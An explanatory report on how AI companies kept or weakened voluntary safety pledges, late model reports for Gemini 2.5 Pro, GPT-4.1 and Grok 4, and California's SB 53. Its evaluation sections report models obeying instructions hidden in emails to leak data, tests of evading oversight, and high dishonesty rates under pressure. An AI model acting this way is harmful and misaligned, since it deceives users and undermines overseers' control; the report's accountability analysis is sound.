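Public reporting is different because companies promised to publish. A company that tested a model thoroughly but kept the results private broke that promise. A score of zero could still be unfair if the researchers missed a document, since companies often take old pages down or make them hard to find on their websites. It could also be unfair if the company owed no report. Inflection, for example, could argue that the July 2023 wording covered only models beyond the industry frontier, which its flagship never passed. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

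Some of the points were also easy to earn. Half the companies made no models that produce images or sound, yet they received full marks for watermarking. Leaving those marks out would lower the overall average to about 50%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

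Several companies had published their own accounts of how they kept the pledge, but Wang and colleagues did not always accept them in their audit. Meta argued that it had shared information with others by publicly releasing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues credited only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not state that the bounty covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues preferred Anthropic's web page, which lists each promise beside what the company says it has done about it. Although the page is also a company's own account, it gives outsiders specific claims to check.

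### The Seoul deadline

At Seoul the companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Outsiders could check this promise with much less interpretation than the others. Ten of the 16 original signatories had published a framework by then: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, though xAI's was only a draft.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025. They are the same ten plus Nvidia and the start-up Magic, which were not among the original 16. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi were still missing from the list, though some of these six may have published a policy that the paper did not count as a framework.

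At least two of the six still had not published an adequate framework well over a year after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that Zhipu.ai had no published framework and recommends that Mistral publish a full one.

Mistral replied that the index penalises open-source companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anyone can download Mistral's models, so businesses that use them can add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models independently. That is a reasonable answer to some low grades, since a company that gives its model away cannot control how every customer runs it. But it does not explain a missing framework, because Mistral had already released open models when it signed the Seoul pledge.

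xAI then missed a deadline of its own. Its February draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development, and the company promised a revised version within three months. The date passed on 10 May 2025 without one, as the Midas Project pointed out at the time. xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, more than three months late and six weeks after it had released Grok 4. Nobody could penalise the delay, but the stated date at least made it obvious. Had xAI promised to revise the draft "in due course", outsiders would have had nothing to count from.

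In its index, the Future of Life Institute criticises xAI's finished document for lacking a procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model. Without one, the thresholds have no practical force.

### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework by a deadline is easier than making definite commitments in it. Stelling and colleagues, who worked with the research group SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

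The companies never promised to meet these criteria, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Comparing the companies with one another is fairer. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most could promise much more without inventing new practices.

The frameworks also differ widely in what companies promise to disclose about their tests. Anthropic scored 77% on this criterion for promising to share summaries with the public, governments and its own staff. OpenAI, which promised to publish the factors behind its decisions on "major deployments", scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43%. It aimed to inform governments if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed a material risk to public safety, but did not commit to publishing its results. None of the 12 companies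 promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

Many of the promises also depend on the company's own judgement. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and often leave it unclear who has the final say. This freedom is somewhat justified when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do, but it makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company has broken a promise.

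These scores cover what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

### How companies weakened their promises

Companies can change the frameworks they write for themselves. At Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached such thresholds. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did.

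Suppose a company's framework requires it to halt a release if tests show that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company then revises the framework to require a halt only if its main rivals have halted too. If the next model fails the test and the rivals have not halted, the company can release it under the current policy, although the old one would have prohibited the release. An outsider who checked only the latest version would find no violation.

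The argument for such a condition is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. This is plausible, but every company can make the same argument about the others. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk relative to their competitors, standards could fall across the industry.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. They recognise that a company may have good reasons to revise a policy as it learns more, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision improves or weakens the policy unless the company records and explains each change. The clinical-trial registry keeps earlier versions of each entry, so a reader can at least see when a sponsor has changed a trial's main outcome.

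The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment and models used only inside the company, and Anthropic's includes commitments to third-party audits. But a company can expand its framework while weakening its most demanding promise. The institute's reviewers thought the loss of the pause pledges had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

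For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, unchanged from winter 2025. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, xAI fell from D to F, and Meta rose from D to D+. On safety frameworks alone, grades ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for Mistral and DeepSeek. DeepSeek was not an original Seoul signatory.

Grading the companies involves more judgement than counting missing documents. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. Four of the nine companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) did not answer the institute's survey, so the panel had less information about them. These are good reasons not to read much into a half-grade change, but they matter less for the finding about the pause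 pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. He said more than half of them had taken part, after almost no interest at first. Answering a survey is a modest step, though, and companies that expect good grades have more reason to take it.

### Whether disclosure is rising or falling

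The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers a longer period, scores AI developers on 100 indicators that cover how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. Wang and colleagues based their audit method on the index's first edition, and two of them, Bommasani and Klyman, have worked on both projects.

The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. This suggests that companies can increase disclosure fairly quickly when someone scores them, but that the gains may not last.

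The fall partly reflects changes to the index. The 2025 edition added new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages do not compare the same companies on the same questions. Many of the indicators also cover topics that the White House and Seoul pledges leave out, such as training data and computing power, so a company could lose points on them and still keep both pledges. The index is therefore fair evidence that general openness did not keep improving after 2024, but weak evidence about safety reports.

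### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a new voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House has since listed as SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the July 2023 pledge, did not sign this one.

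*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

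The signatories disagreed with some of the president's circle about how much the accord had achieved. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

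The September text contained no dates. The companies agreed them on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
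- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee to review its compliance.

On paper, this fills some of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' own frameworks a year earlier. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10% on external audits, because they mentioned outside expertise without committing to an independent audit. Anthropic already promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. Of the six signatories, only OpenAI had clearly provided for a board committee to oversee such risks.

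The accord also improves on the 2023 pledge by being more precise. Wang and colleagues had recommended commitments specific enough for people to tell when a company had met them, and "hire an external auditor by 31 December" comes much closer to that than "empower trust and safety teams".

But a company can hire an auditor on time and still publish nothing, because none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings. The reports go to the company's own board. As Stan points out, the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. They also choose the auditors and presumably pay them, and the minimum standards due in January are internal. Hiring an auditor resembles registering a clinical trial, which researchers do far more reliably than they report results.

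The task force could supply some of the outside monitoring that the White House did not set up in 2023. It has already met the companies to discuss how they will carry out the accord, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that announced the deadlines. If the task force also announces in January which companies missed them, it will do roughly what Norman Lamb's committee did with British universities. But Lamb could quote each university's reporting rate from a public tracker, while the task force would have to rely largely on what the companies tell it. The accord also creates no regulatory requirement that the task force could enforce against a company that had not hired an auditor.

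## Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Individual releases show some of what the audit by Wang and colleagues left out, including how late the safety reports came. Between March and July 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a major model without one. Google and OpenAI gave reasons, which we can compare with the wording of the pledges. xAI did not answer reporters' questions, but it later published a model card that some of the press missed.

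### How long Gemini 2.5 Pro went without a full report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, Google's official announcement, called it the company's "most intelligent AI model" and wrote that it led a popular ranking of chatbots by a significant margin. The safety documents followed in stages:

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
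| 25 March | Google releases the model as "experimental", with no safety report | 0 |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Google adds results from tests for dangerous capabilities | 34 |
| 9 May | Google revises the card to cover a newer version of the model | 45 |
| 17 June | Google releases the final version, with a full technical report of the same date | 84 |
| 29 August | PauseAI publishes a letter of protest from 60 British lawmakers | 157 |

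The 28 April and 29 August dates come from TIME, and the others come from Google's pages. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the full report appeared months after the final version of the model. That seems to be a mistake, because Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page gives 17 June as the final version's release date. Google had told reporters in April that it would publish the detailed report with the final version, and it did.

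Even an 84-day wait matters because AI models have short lives. Google Cloud's page lists a retirement date of 17 June 2026 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 449 days after its first release, so the public lacked the full report for about 19% of the model's planned life. FDAAA gives trial sponsors a year, and the same deadline here would have fallen less than three months before Google planned to withdraw the model.

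### The "experimental" defence

Google's main defence was that it had not fully released the model. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the company first gives an experimental model a limited release to collect feedback, then publishes a model card at the production launch. Two weeks later Google was calling the model a "preview". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said any suggestion that Google had broken a commitment was "inaccurate".

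The White House pledge covers public releases of models beyond the industry frontier and makes no exception for previews. Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro as ahead of its rivals. Google's short *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) shows the model losing to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a software engineering test, 63.8% to 70.3%, but Google did not argue that the model was too weak for the pledge to cover.

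Google limited the release only at first. On 25 March, it offered the model to developers and paying subscribers of its Gemini app. Within days it had extended access to the app's free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. Google's full report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives the app's total users as 400 million. Many of them probably never chose this model, and Google restricted what people could do with the preview. Even if only one in a hundred tried it, that would be 4 million people.

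Google changed the model's label from "experimental" to "preview" without changing the model, so the April card described a model that people had already been using for three weeks. All the card's performance figures for Gemini come from the version Google released on 25 March. A footnote Google added to the card on 9 May renames the April "preview" as "Experimental (03-25)" (Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025)).

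A company can publish a provisional card for an early release and update it, as Google did twice within a month. It can then learn from the release without writing the long report it may not want to write on a model it is about to change. The "experimental" label works like the certificate that lets a trial sponsor delay reporting its results, except that the company grants the label to itself and sets no end date. A footnote in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index, says that Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model. Under Doshi's rule, Google would never have to publish a card for such a model.

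Google had a better argument in the wording of the pledges, which set no deadline for reports on individual models. On a literal reading of them, a company that publishes after 22 days has still kept its promise, though late.

### Whether the tests came before the release

Google also maintained that it had tested the model before releasing it. This does not resolve a complaint about publication, but it is relevant to another promise, which the companies made at Seoul, to assess a model's risks before deploying it.

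The documents leave some doubt about how much Google had tested by 25 March. In a statement first issued on 2 April and quoted by Nolan and Kahn, a spokesperson listed two kinds of pre-release testing: evaluations during development, and "assurance evaluations" by staff outside the development team. The spokesperson did not mention the tests for dangerous capabilities that Google's safety framework requires. In the April card, Google listed those tests among work done "prior to release" but gave no results. In the May version, it dropped that phrase and described the tests separately. It also wrote that its evaluations of the older Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level.

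Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the think tank Center for Democracy and Technology, had suspected in April that Google released the model before finishing its safety tests. The changes in wording are consistent with his suspicion, but they may also be ordinary editing. Google could have settled the question by dating each test.

The order matters because the tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached Google's alert threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. Google sets this threshold well below the level it considers dangerous, so that it has time to prepare. It responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. People who defend computer systems might also have wanted time to prepare, but Google published no results of these tests until 28 April.

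Outside testing seems to have come later still. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, only after the March release. In the June report, it said outside groups had tested a version labelled 05-06, a date six weeks after the first release, but not the final version. The Seoul text commits companies to considering outside evaluations "as appropriate", so this was probably not a breach, but outsiders had no chance to raise a problem before the public had the model.

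### The lawmakers' letter

The letter of 29 August came from a cross-party group that included the former defence secretary Des Browne. PauseAI, which organised it, accused Google in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* of violating the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment, and of explicitly violating paragraph VIII, the promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part.

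The charge under paragraph VIII is stronger than the complaint about timing. In April, reporters asked Google whether any government had tested the model, and it did not answer. The June report explained the outside testing at some length but identified the testers only as civil society and commercial organisations. In August, Google confirmed the UK institute's involvement and named three other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The June report had therefore left out the government tester, although governments are the first example in the text. That omission matters even if, as a company could reply, paragraph VIII has no deadline either.

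The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and give the dates of their work. These changes would have removed most of the ambiguity in the case. Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its commitments, but it did not offer a timetable.

Norman Lamb's letters to British universities had produced much more, but Lamb could summon the universities' leaders and point to specific missing results. The 60 lawmakers wrote as individuals, 73 days after Google published its full report, so they had no overdue document to demand and could only ask the company to do better next time.

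### A thin card and a full one

Google's April card and its June report show how much two safety reports on successive versions of one model can differ.

| Subject | Card of 16 April | Report of 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Changes since an older model, without the actual rates | Changes since an older model, plus a 24.3% rate of dangerous-content violations under automated attack |
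| Instructions hidden in emails | Nothing | Attacks succeeded in 30.8% to 63.8% of scenarios, depending on the method |
| Cyberattacks | No results | Solved 6 of 12 hard challenges and reached the alert threshold |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No results | Detailed and sometimes usable answers, but not consistent help with all the key steps |
| Evading oversight | No results | Solved 2 of 5 tests of stealth and 2 of 11 tests of awareness of its own situation |
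| Bias | Nothing | More unfounded guesses about people with lighter skin in images |
| Outside testers | Nothing | Methods and general findings, without names |

The April card is thin by the standard of the White House pledge, which lists what a report should include. Google briefly covered its safety evaluations and the model's limitations, but included nothing on bias and no results on dangerous capabilities or from adversarial testing (red teaming). It stated that its few safety figures came from automated tests, not red teaming. The June report covers everything on the list.

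A business that read only the April card would have learned that the model's main safety problems were refusing too many harmless requests and sounding "preachy". It could then have connected the model to its staff's email without knowing that an attacker could often trick the model into sending out private information. In Google's test, the attacker hid instructions in an email that the user asked the model to summarise. The most effective method got the model to send out a made-up passport number in 63.8% of 500 scenarios.

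Some of the more reassuring figures also changed. In April, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro broke its safety rules on image questions 4.2% less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In June, it reported 1.8% more violations than the older model, though its reviewers found none of them egregious. The change shows that a single relative score tells readers little, but not that the model got worse, because Google had revised its tests and was measuring a later version.

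Google later replaced the April card with the longer one at the same web address. A reader in May would have found a detailed document and might not have realised how little the first version contained. The April version survives in copies that outsiders saved.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models for software developers, and said it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". That same week, OpenAI published a safety report for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

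The scores in Google's May model card support the factual claim. The card compares GPT-4.1 with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using rivals' published scores where Google had them. On a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4.1 scored 66.3%, o3 scored 83.3% and the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0%. GPT-4.1 also scored lower than both on the software engineering test, at 54.6%.

OpenAI's position also fits the pledge. In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a company spokesperson pointed to a 2023 post about models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", the limit OpenAI had accepted at the White House. GPT-4.1 was below that limit, and it would also have been exempt under the September 2023 version, which compares a new model with the company's own best.

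That makes GPT-4.1 a clearer example of a weak promise than a broken one. Businesses do not always buy the most powerful model. Many were using the older GPT-4o, and OpenAI marketed GPT-4.1 as an improvement on it. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports a gain of 21.4 percentage points on the software engineering test and says OpenAI had added the model to ChatGPT. OpenAI had judged GPT-4o's risks to be below the level that would block a release. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether the same was true of the more capable GPT-4.1.

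SplxAI, a security company, ran its own tests on a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules, simulating more than 1,000 cases. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, and it had written the instructions for GPT-4o. OpenAI had warned that GPT-4.1 needed more explicit instructions. The researchers got better results when they rewrote theirs using OpenAI's advice, which took four to five hours. Their finding therefore shows that a business could weaken its chatbot by switching models and changing nothing else, more than it shows that GPT-4.1 was unsafe. At the White House, OpenAI had promised to report limitations that affect how people ought to use a model, but only for frontier models.

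The spokesperson also cited OpenAI's revised safety framework, which concentrates on releases with a "plausible chance" of reaching a risk threshold that an existing safeguards report does not address. This test is more sensible than rank because it depends on the danger a model poses rather than on what competitors have released, but OpenAI applies it itself. When a trial is exempt from FDAAA, its registry entry usually shows outsiders why. OpenAI could have published something similar for GPT-4.1 in a page or two, giving the scores that put it below o3 and naming the earlier report that covered its risks.

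Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had a related complaint that OpenAI should have been clearer that it had withdrawn a commitment. He accepted that people could disagree about whether to test models like this one, and he thought withdrawing a commitment was better than ignoring it.

### An updated mode on an older model

Google defended a later release by pointing to its underlying model. On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer before answering. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any such evaluations.

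A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations, which supported the decision to launch. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so users had access to an undocumented frontier model for seven days.

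The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. The jump in score is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a mode that reasons for longer should score higher than the ordinary model. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison.

Even if Google's account is accurate, its first answer does not meet the terms of its own framework. The promise depends on how well the updated system performs, whichever model it runs on. Tests of Gemini 3 Pro alone cannot show what the model can do with much more time to reason. Google may have recognised this, since it ran further evaluations. The framework required Google to evaluate the update but, as Gallagher quotes it, not to publish the results, so outsiders had only the spokesperson's word that the tests went well.

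### When xAI published a card for Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), a page for customers of its cloud service. Eight days later Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found no safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, responded that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. xAI never joined the White House pledge, but it had promised at Seoul to be open about its risk assessments.

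On 29 August TIME reported that xAI had still published nothing on Grok 4, but a model card very probably existed by then. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "last updated" 20 August, 42 days after the release and the same day that xAI published its finished safety framework. That date doesn't prove when xAI posted the card, but xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, also refers to "the Grok 4 model card". xAI may have posted the Grok 4 card with so little publicity that reporters missed it.

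The card reported that Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% on a test of practical virology on which human experts averaged 22.1%. xAI described the model's biology skills as its area of highest concern and said it had installed filters against help with biological weapons, but did not say when. On a test of honesty under pressure, the model contradicted its own beliefs on 43% of the questions.

The delay also meant that the card reported results for the versions available in August, not the one released in July. Soon after the release, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions, and xAI changed the model's standing instructions. xAI credits such instructions with much of the improvement in the model's behaviour, so readers cannot work out from the card how the July version would have scored.

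The Grok 4 card is seven pages long before its references, about the same length as Google's April card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but xAI included actual scores for biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. However, xAI had not tested for radiological or nuclear risks, and it did not name the outsiders who had tested the model's hacking skills.

### Which failure each release shows

OpenAI also released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up its findings, in February 2025 and published a report on it 22 days later, according to TIME. A week after xAI published a framework that barred models with a dishonesty rate above 50%, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI justified this by saying the limit did not apply to a coding model, although it acknowledged in the model's card that people could also use the model for general chat.

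| Release | Time to first safety report | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI), February 2025 | 22 days | Late |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 22 days | Late, and thin until 28 April |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No separate report | Missing, but probably not owed under the pledge |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | About 42 days | Late |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | No clear delay | Different standard from xAI's own |
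| Updated Deep Think (Google), February 2026 | 7 days, if it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Late, or a different standard from Google's own |

Late reporting was the most common failure in this group, and the failure that a deadline in the pledges would have made hardest to dispute. A deadline would not have led to a report on GPT-4.1, because that dispute was about which models the pledges covered.

### Reports on the 2026 releases

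The three companies' record on major models looks better in 2026. In February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with a safety report. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March and called it a "frontier model" in its *Model Release Notes*, so it could not have avoided a safety report by arguing, as it did for GPT-4.1, that the model was not a frontier model.

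xAI has continued to publish cards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has the date 7 April, and the company has also published at least two versions of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, one longer than the other. These are weaker evidence of punctuality, because the date on a card does not show whether people were already using the model.

xAI has also adopted a practice that Google could have used in 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August and revised five days later, opens with a list of changes. Readers can see that xAI added some results and corrected its figures on four tests, including the honesty test and one on self-harm. Corrections so soon after the card's date suggest that xAI may have prepared it in a hurry. But a company that has to publish on the day of release will sometimes make mistakes, and a prompt report with a record of corrections is more useful than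 a polished one that arrives six weeks late.

California's transparency law took effect in January 2026 and may have encouraged companies to publish on time. But OpenAI had already published same-day reports for GPT-5 and other models in 2025, so the law cannot be the only reason. More recent complaints are mostly about information that companies leave out and about updates, like Deep Think, that a company does not treat as new models. In September 2026, for example, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting risk assessments.

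## California's transparency law in its first year

On 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turned some of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. It sets a deadline for safety reports, which the White House and Seoul pledges did not, and requires large companies to follow the safety frameworks they write. By December, a watchdog group had twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, and the state had sued the company, though apparently not to collect fines under that law.

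### Which models and companies the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual steps of arithmetic, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA's archived copy of the text. Developers must count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and uses another 3 × 10^25 to teach it to reason, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

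Under this definition, OpenAI could not have exempted GPT-4.1 by pointing out that other models outperformed it. Outsiders could check that claim against published test scores, but they usually can't check how much computing power a company used, just as auditors of clinical trials could not see some of the confidential fields that determine whether the US reporting law applies. The legislature seems to have foreseen this problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes the definitions need and consider whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a given company or model.

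A company's duties also depend on its revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about a model, and they face no fine if they don't, because the penalties in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* apply only to large ones. A start-up with $300 million in revenue could release a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, publish nothing, and owe no fine under SB 53.

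An earlier version of the bill would have treated that start-up as large. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents. They also excluded models below the computing threshold and dropped independent audits that would have been required from 2030. They removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology recommends changes in coverage, and the legislature must pass them.

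### What a report must contain and when it is due

A developer must publish a "transparency report" before it deploys a new frontier model or at the same time. It must do the same for a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report has seven items: the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of:

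- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- anything else it did to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

A company may put all of this in a system card or model card instead of a separate document.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's evasion of its developer's or user's control. The White House pledge also covers a model's limitations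 and its effects on fairness and bias, which a report under SB 53 can leave out.

The deadline is far stricter than the year that US law gives sponsors of clinical trials to report results, and it would have covered the worst delays of 2025. Assuming both models passed the computing threshold, Google would have had to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by 25 March, 22 days earlier than it did, and xAI could not have waited about six weeks to publish its report on Grok 4. The first version of Google's report would also have been inadequate because it contained no results from tests for dangerous capabilities.

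Google's "experimental" label would probably not have kept the release from counting as deployment under SB 53. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could have argued that collecting feedback is a form of evaluation, but that would be hard to defend when anyone could use the model for free in a popular app.

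Updates to existing models are a harder case, because each large developer sets its own criteria in its framework for when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Google updated its Deep Think mode in February 2026, after the law took effect. If the update counted as substantial under Google's criteria, a report was due that day; otherwise none was required, however much the model's scores had risen.

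The law also leaves companies a lot of freedom over detail. They have to publish only "summaries", with no minimum length or list of required tests. A company could arguably comply by writing that it had tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon and had found the risk below its threshold. It can also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But it must describe what it has removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. These requirements improve on the pledges, under which a company could withhold the same material without telling anyone it existed.

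### A legal duty to keep one's own promises

Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how they set risk thresholds, use outside evaluators, protect model weights and manage risks from models they use internally. The law requires them to comply with their framework but does not prescribe what they should decide on any of these topics. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini.

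The law requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. This partly addresses the quiet weakening of frameworks that the Future of Life Institute and others had criticised, though developers can still weaken their promises. A company could also change its policy, release a model under the new rules the next day, and not disclose the change until almost a month later.

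The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. It also has no daily fine like the one in the clinical-trials law, so a company that has already missed the deadline may have little financial reason to hurry, unless it expects a court to treat a longer delay as more severe.

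### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint shows how hard it can be to establish what a company's own rules require. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards for any model with a high cyber risk, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI read it as requiring them only if the model also had long-range autonomy.

Neither side would have had to prove its reading under a voluntary pledge, but SB 53 lets the Attorney General take the dispute to court, which would have to choose between the two readings. Even if the court preferred OpenAI's reading, the state could ask what evidence OpenAI had that the model lacked such autonomy.

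OpenAI's admission that the wording was ambiguous might help it in court, because a judge may hesitate to fine a company over a sentence with two reasonable readings. But OpenAI wrote the sentence, and a company should not gain much from its own unclear drafting. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not failures to follow a framework. So if a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, an honest mistake might lower OpenAI's fine, but OpenAI would still have violated the law.

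The Midas Project was able to challenge OpenAI's decision because the company had explained it in the safety report it published with the model. The complaint was reasonable, but it was not about concealment.

### OpenAI's new framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* specifically for SB 53. The document is, by its own terms, the company's official framework under the law, and it also serves as the public summary of the company's safety policy under a European code of practice. OpenAI kept its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and uses it partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

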